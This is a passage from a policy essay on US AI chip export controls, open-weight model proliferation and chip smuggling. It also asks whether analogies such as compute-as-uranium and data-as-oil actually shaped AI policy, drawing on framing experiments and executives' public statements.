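Neither bill would produce anything like a safeguards system, because the technology for checking what chips have computed is not developed enough. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, from ready to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today. The tools that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are among the least developed. He suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because hardware that nobody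 can tamper with may not be achievable.

### Weights that anyone can download

Even if the chip controls worked perfectly and only a few companies could train the most capable models, one of them could still publish its weights. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

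Publishing model weights has no nuclear counterpart. A country that gives away highly enriched uranium has less of it afterwards, and the recipient has only what it was given. A developer that publishes weights gives away the result of training but keeps its own copy, and every recipient can supply the rest of the world. Nobody can undo the release. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and let the IAEA examine its records and material, but Barnett argues that a country could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it.

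American companies are already using models that the chip controls were supposed to hold back. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Record, which covered the report, gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called their adoption a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work.

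As proliferation, this runs in an unexpected direction, from the country under the controls to the country imposing them. It shows how quickly useful weights spread, but not that anything dangerous has spread, since a model that answers questions about a holiday rental isn't a weapon. If a future open model could guide someone through making a virus, people in every country on the American embargo list could download it too, and barring it from federal contracts wouldn't stop them.

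The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule abolished that category of control. The category never covered published weights, so abolishing it makes little difference to open models, but it leaves American export law even more focused on chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on what people may ask a model to do. Limits on requests work when the model runs on its developer's computers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove those limits.

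Chips still limit what people can do with a copy of a model. A few chips can run one model for a small group, but a company needs an enormous data centre to keep a hundred thousand copies working on a problem day and night. Chip controls may therefore restrain harms that depend on scale, such as a vast automated hacking campaign, long after they stop restraining harms that depend on one good answer from a model.

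### Signs that the controls still bind

Despite these leaks, Chinese developers behave as if American chips are hard to get. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers would not pay that much extra if the legal alternatives were as good.

China has had limited alternatives to Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, most of them versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites this kind of shortfall to argue that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

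The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall at least another six months behind its old schedule every time. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, so everyone who downloads them, including American companies, would also wait longer.

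This is a forecast by unnamed people about something that may not happen, and a company that wants sympathy or subsidies has reason to sound worried. The same report also describes a delay that has already occurred. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but didn't. One source said this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. So at least some of the delay came from controlling access to finished models, which has no precedent in uranium controls.

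That month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, better software made up for some of the hardware Z.AI lacked, much as the efficiency estimates would suggest.

### What buying time would mean

Chatham House says the chip controls aim to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. It expects them largely to fail because smuggling is widespread and developers are learning to do more with less compute. Defenders of the controls can accept both points, since a control that everyone eventually gets around may still be worth having if the delay is long enough.

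The length of the delay depends on the same yearly gain that wears down the thresholds. Suppose one developer has five times as much compute as another, and both have equally good methods. If the second developer's compute doesn't grow, it reaches the first one's present level after

log(5) ÷ log(yearly gain) years

The wait is about a year and a half at a threefold gain and about eight months at a tenfold gain. Smuggling, distillation and new chips shorten it. A country denied plutonium, by contrast, gains nothing by waiting for the required amount to shrink.

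On this view, it is fairer to judge the controls by the time between the first American model with a particular ability and the first Chinese one than by whether China ever matches today's best American model, since it will. For safety, the time until anyone can download such a model matters more. If the controls work, both gaps should be longer than they would have been otherwise. An increase from six months to a year after the November rule would be good evidence, unless the delay came mainly from the crackdown on distillation. If the gaps stay at six months while Chinese companies pay double for their chips, the controls are raising costs without adding much delay.

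The controls could also backfire by encouraging China to make its own chips, which Washington couldn't withhold. Tang and Tran's finding weakens this objection, because China has kept trying to make its own chips even when the United States offered to sell it some. The controls would still succeed only if Chinese chipmakers stayed well behind for as long as the policy is supposed to last.

A longer American lead is a success in itself for officials who mainly want to win a competition, but for anyone worried about catastrophic misuse, it helps only if software companies fix flaws in their products, laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, or governments agree on inspections before the ability to cause such harm spreads. Companies can repair a lot of software in eight months, but governments probably need longer to negotiate a treaty.

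This is too little time to build the inspectors' equipment. Ansari cites an estimate that meters and similar controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Even if efficiency improved threefold each year, an ability that now takes 32,000 chips for 90 days would take about 77 chips after five and a half years and about 5 after eight.

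## Whether the comparisons caused the policies

The comparison with uranium may have led governments to try to control chips, even if it is a poor guide to how to control them. Or governments may have wanted to control chips anyway and found the comparison a convenient way to explain their policies.

Comparisons may change what people propose or support (the influence hypothesis), or people may already know what they want and choose comparisons that suit it (the selection hypothesis). Both can be true, because a politician may choose a comparison for tactical reasons and still persuade voters with it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the interviews, group discussions and experimental surveys behind the institute's advice on "shifting the discourse". People who test language this way are selecting it because they believe it will have influence.

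Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes a case where politics determined which comparison was acceptable, and that comparison then seems to have influenced research for decades. In the early 1950s, Soviet anti-American campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools for thinking rather than as machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

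### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that metaphors influence policy preferences comes from experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. All the students saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half read that it was a "virus infecting" it. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report.

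In later experiments in the same paper, a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce a similar gap. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect, so the word had to describe crime. The metaphor influenced which issue people wanted to investigate when it opened the report, but not when it came at the end, which suggests that people used it to interpret what they read next.

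In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to reproduce the effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw. In the largest experiment, the average on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement) was 1.10 for "problem", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.05 for "beast".

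In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had rated one of the answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When they recoded that answer, they found a gap of about five percentage points in the data from Steen's largest experiment.

Recoding someone else's data can change the result, so their new experiment with 521 people is better evidence because it offered only two choices, more street patrols or better education. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group. The metaphor made a difference of about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. In 2011 the same researchers had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

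In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and found the expected difference, but it was statistically significant only when they excluded 30 answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

Metaphors probably influence opinion, but usually not by much. Across 91 experiments on political topics, with nearly 35,000 participants, metaphorical descriptions shifted opinion by an average of 0.11 standard deviations compared with literal ones. The average was 0.04 when the versions differed only in a few metaphorical words, and 0.22, which is still small, when the metaphor organised the whole description.

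Experiments may test milder metaphors than those used in real political speech. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse speeches and articles tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. Hearing a slogan for twenty years might also influence people more than reading it once.

Policymakers often have firm views already. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effects of framing often weaken or disappear among people with strong opinions, and that the crime metaphors didn't move Republicans. Yet wording can still sway experts, as it did physicians and public-policy professionals who judged hypothetical cases without the usual context. A comparison to uranium is therefore unlikely to change the mind of an official who has worked on China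 for thirty years, but it might sway a legislator new to AI policy.

### Experiments on AI

Research shows that messages about AI can change support for regulating it. In a 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans, good news about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, while bad news raised support for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Human extinction had the least potential in every demographic group.

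These experiments changed the facts or the subject, so they don't show the effect of a comparison. Calling data oil suggests a way to think about data without adding a fact about it, unlike telling readers that AI uses a lot of electricity.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans. The metaphors, together with how warm, capable and human they made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. But because people supplied their own metaphors, someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor out of distrust. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) leans towards the view that people choose metaphors that fit their existing attitudes. It found that the belief that AI would make life easier was the strongest predictor of whether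 people saw it as an opportunity, though a survey can't establish which came first.

None of these studies tests a resource comparison for data or compute. A good test would give everyone the same facts about data, then describe it to some people as oil, to others as sunlight and to the rest in literal terms. It would ask about royalties, open data and privacy rules. Detecting an effect four times out of five takes roughly

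16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

people per version. That is about 1,300 for the average effect of 0.11 and 10,000 for an effect of 0.04. Samples of this size are feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on beliefs about AI's economic effects. Recruiting enough legislators would be much harder.

### Evidence from real decisions

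Even a perfect experiment on voters wouldn't show why a particular government acted. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, which sorts political metaphors into 49 types, warns that citing experiments from other fields can lend claims about political speech more authority than they deserve. A historical claim needs historical evidence, of which three kinds matter most:

1. The comparison appears in the text that settled the policy, or in its drafters' records.
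2. The comparison came before the proposal.
3. No other reason would have been enough to produce the policy.

The third is the hardest to establish and the most important. Somebody may have added a comparison to the text at the end as decoration, so its presence doesn't show that it shaped the policy. A comparison may also have shaped a policy without appearing in the text, since people can miss what influences them, as the students who read about Addison usually did.

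Shared details are another clue. If an AI rule contains a peculiar feature of oil law, it was probably based partly on oil law, because its drafters are unlikely to have come up with the same feature independently.

### The chip controls of October 2022

BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The reasons it gave in the rule were mainly military. BIS wrote that AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and help with radar and jamming. It also objected to the use of facial recognition in human rights abuses. BIS mentioned nuclear weapons only because supercomputers can help design them, a reason that doesn't depend on chips being like uranium.

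Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the strategy in a speech. He said the United States used to think it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". His argument was about staying ahead of a rival, whereas nonproliferation policy tries to stop any new country, including friendly ones, from getting nuclear weapons.

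The United States had restricted computer exports for decades. From 1949 it and its allies coordinated limits on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which listed computers as industrial goods, separately from weapons and nuclear items. In the 1960s the United States also held up sales of powerful computers to France, an ally, because the French nuclear weapons programme wanted them. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply chips for Chinese supercomputers, again citing work on nuclear weapons.

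The 2022 rule's formula, copied from earlier export controls, also points to this tradition. By the early 1990s, American export rules rated computers by combining their speed with the length of the numbers they handled. The 2022 rule multiplied the same two quantities to decide which AI chips needed a licence, and it contained nothing resembling the IAEA's stocktaking.

The timing gives little support to the idea that the uranium comparison caused the policies. Scholars had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history before 2022, but Shavit, Baker, and Sastry and colleagues published their detailed work on compute controls afterwards. Some officials may have had uranium in mind, but military rivalry and seventy years of export controls are enough to explain what they did.

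### The Sanders bill

The evidence of influence is stronger for Sanders's bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. The bill's findings cite Alaska's fund. The comparison also predates the bill, since Thornhill used Alaska in 2017 as a model for sharing the wealth of data companies.

But Sanders wanted to transfer company shares long before he proposed an AI fund. As a presidential candidate in 2019, he said large companies should give their workers 2% of their shares each year until the workers owned at least 20%. Workers would also have elected 45% of each board. His method of taking newly issued shares is closer to a 1970s Swedish plan than to Alaska's royalties, and doesn't come from Alaska. The economist Rudolf Meidner drew up the Swedish plan for trade unions, and under it companies would have issued new shares to union-controlled funds.

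Alaska's fund more plausibly influenced who would benefit and how. The 2019 plan gave shares to each company's workers, while the 2026 bill pays the whole public from a permanent fund. Both the bill and Alaska's current rules limit annual withdrawals to 5% of the fund's value. The bill's limit may come from Alaska, but 5% is a common figure, and American law requires most private foundations to pay out about that much each year.

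Some advocates probably also chose the comparison because it made a policy they already wanted easier to accept. Alaska usually votes Republican and its residents like their dividend, so a democratic socialist who wants public ownership can cite it as a much more reassuring example than Swedish trade unions.

### Comparisons that suit the speaker

OpenAI's choice of comparisons has changed with its circumstances. In May 2023, OpenAI called for nuclear-style inspections, and Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2026 he compared AI to a metered utility when speaking to infrastructure investors, and OpenAI discussed a fund modelled on Alaska's while seeking good relations with the government.

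The nuclear comparison was also convenient for OpenAI. Proposing inspections made the company look responsible when ChatGPT had just alarmed many politicians, and licences might have slowed its competitors.

The pattern is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere. The comparisons concern different problems, and someone could consistently want inspections, cheap access and a public fund. In 2021, before he mentioned the IAEA, Altman had already proposed paying the public in company shares. The reversal on licensing is stronger evidence, because he changed his position on the same policy.

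Executives at Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, described AI as infrastructure like the internet and electricity, and the same week he called the export controls "a failure". He wants developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American technology, and has compared this to the world's use of the dollar. He rejects comparisons between his chips and nuclear weapons.

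At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that allowing the chip sales was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". This is exaggerated even as a nuclear comparison, since a chip is more like a centrifuge than a bomb.

Each comparison suits the business interests of the speaker who made it. About 13% of Nvidia's revenue came from China in the year to January 2025, and every country that treats AI as basic infrastructure is a potential customer. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it benefits if Chinese developers are short of chips.

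Amodei's comparison matches Anthropic's commercial interests less closely, however. Two months before he spoke, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also needs Nvidia's chips. Anthropic says it has given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei was therefore taking some commercial risk, which makes it more likely that he believes what he says. Huang may be equally sincere, but his comparisons carried no commercial risk for him.

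### How the evidence differs between comparisons

| Comparison | Evidence that it influenced policy | Evidence that speakers selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as oil | Weak: people used it for royalties, free public data and antitrust | Strong |
| Data as sunlight | Weak: open data policies are older | Strong: Google used it the day after a privacy fine |
| Data as a national reserve | Weak in India, which restricted payment data before Ambani's speech | Strong: Ambani owns India's largest mobile network |
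| AI profits as oil revenue | Moderate, for the form of Sanders's fund | Moderate |
| Data as a commons | Moderate, for the design of shared institutions | Moderate |
| AI as electricity | Weak: it supports opposite policies | Strong |
| Compute as oil | Weak: the Pax Silica declaration doesn't mention oil | Moderate |
| Compute as uranium, in export controls | Weak | Moderate |
| Compute as uranium, in treaty proposals | Strong, for their design | Moderate |

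None of these judgements rests on an experiment. When people have used the same comparison for opposite ends, as they have with oil and with electricity, it can't have determined what they wanted, though it may have made their arguments more persuasive.

The comparisons' influence is easiest to see in the design of proposed institutions. OpenAI named the IAEA as its model in 2023, O'Keefe adapted Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, and Al Ramiah and colleagues borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Without those precedents, the proposals would probably look different. But the proposers were already worried about advanced AI, which is why they looked for precedents. No government has adopted any of these plans.

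Commons advocates also had their cause before anyone rated AI projects against Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources. People were already sharing software and encyclopedia articles. Her work gave advocates a way to check what their institutions lacked, such as penalties for members who misbehave, and that may lead them to write rules they would otherwise leave out.
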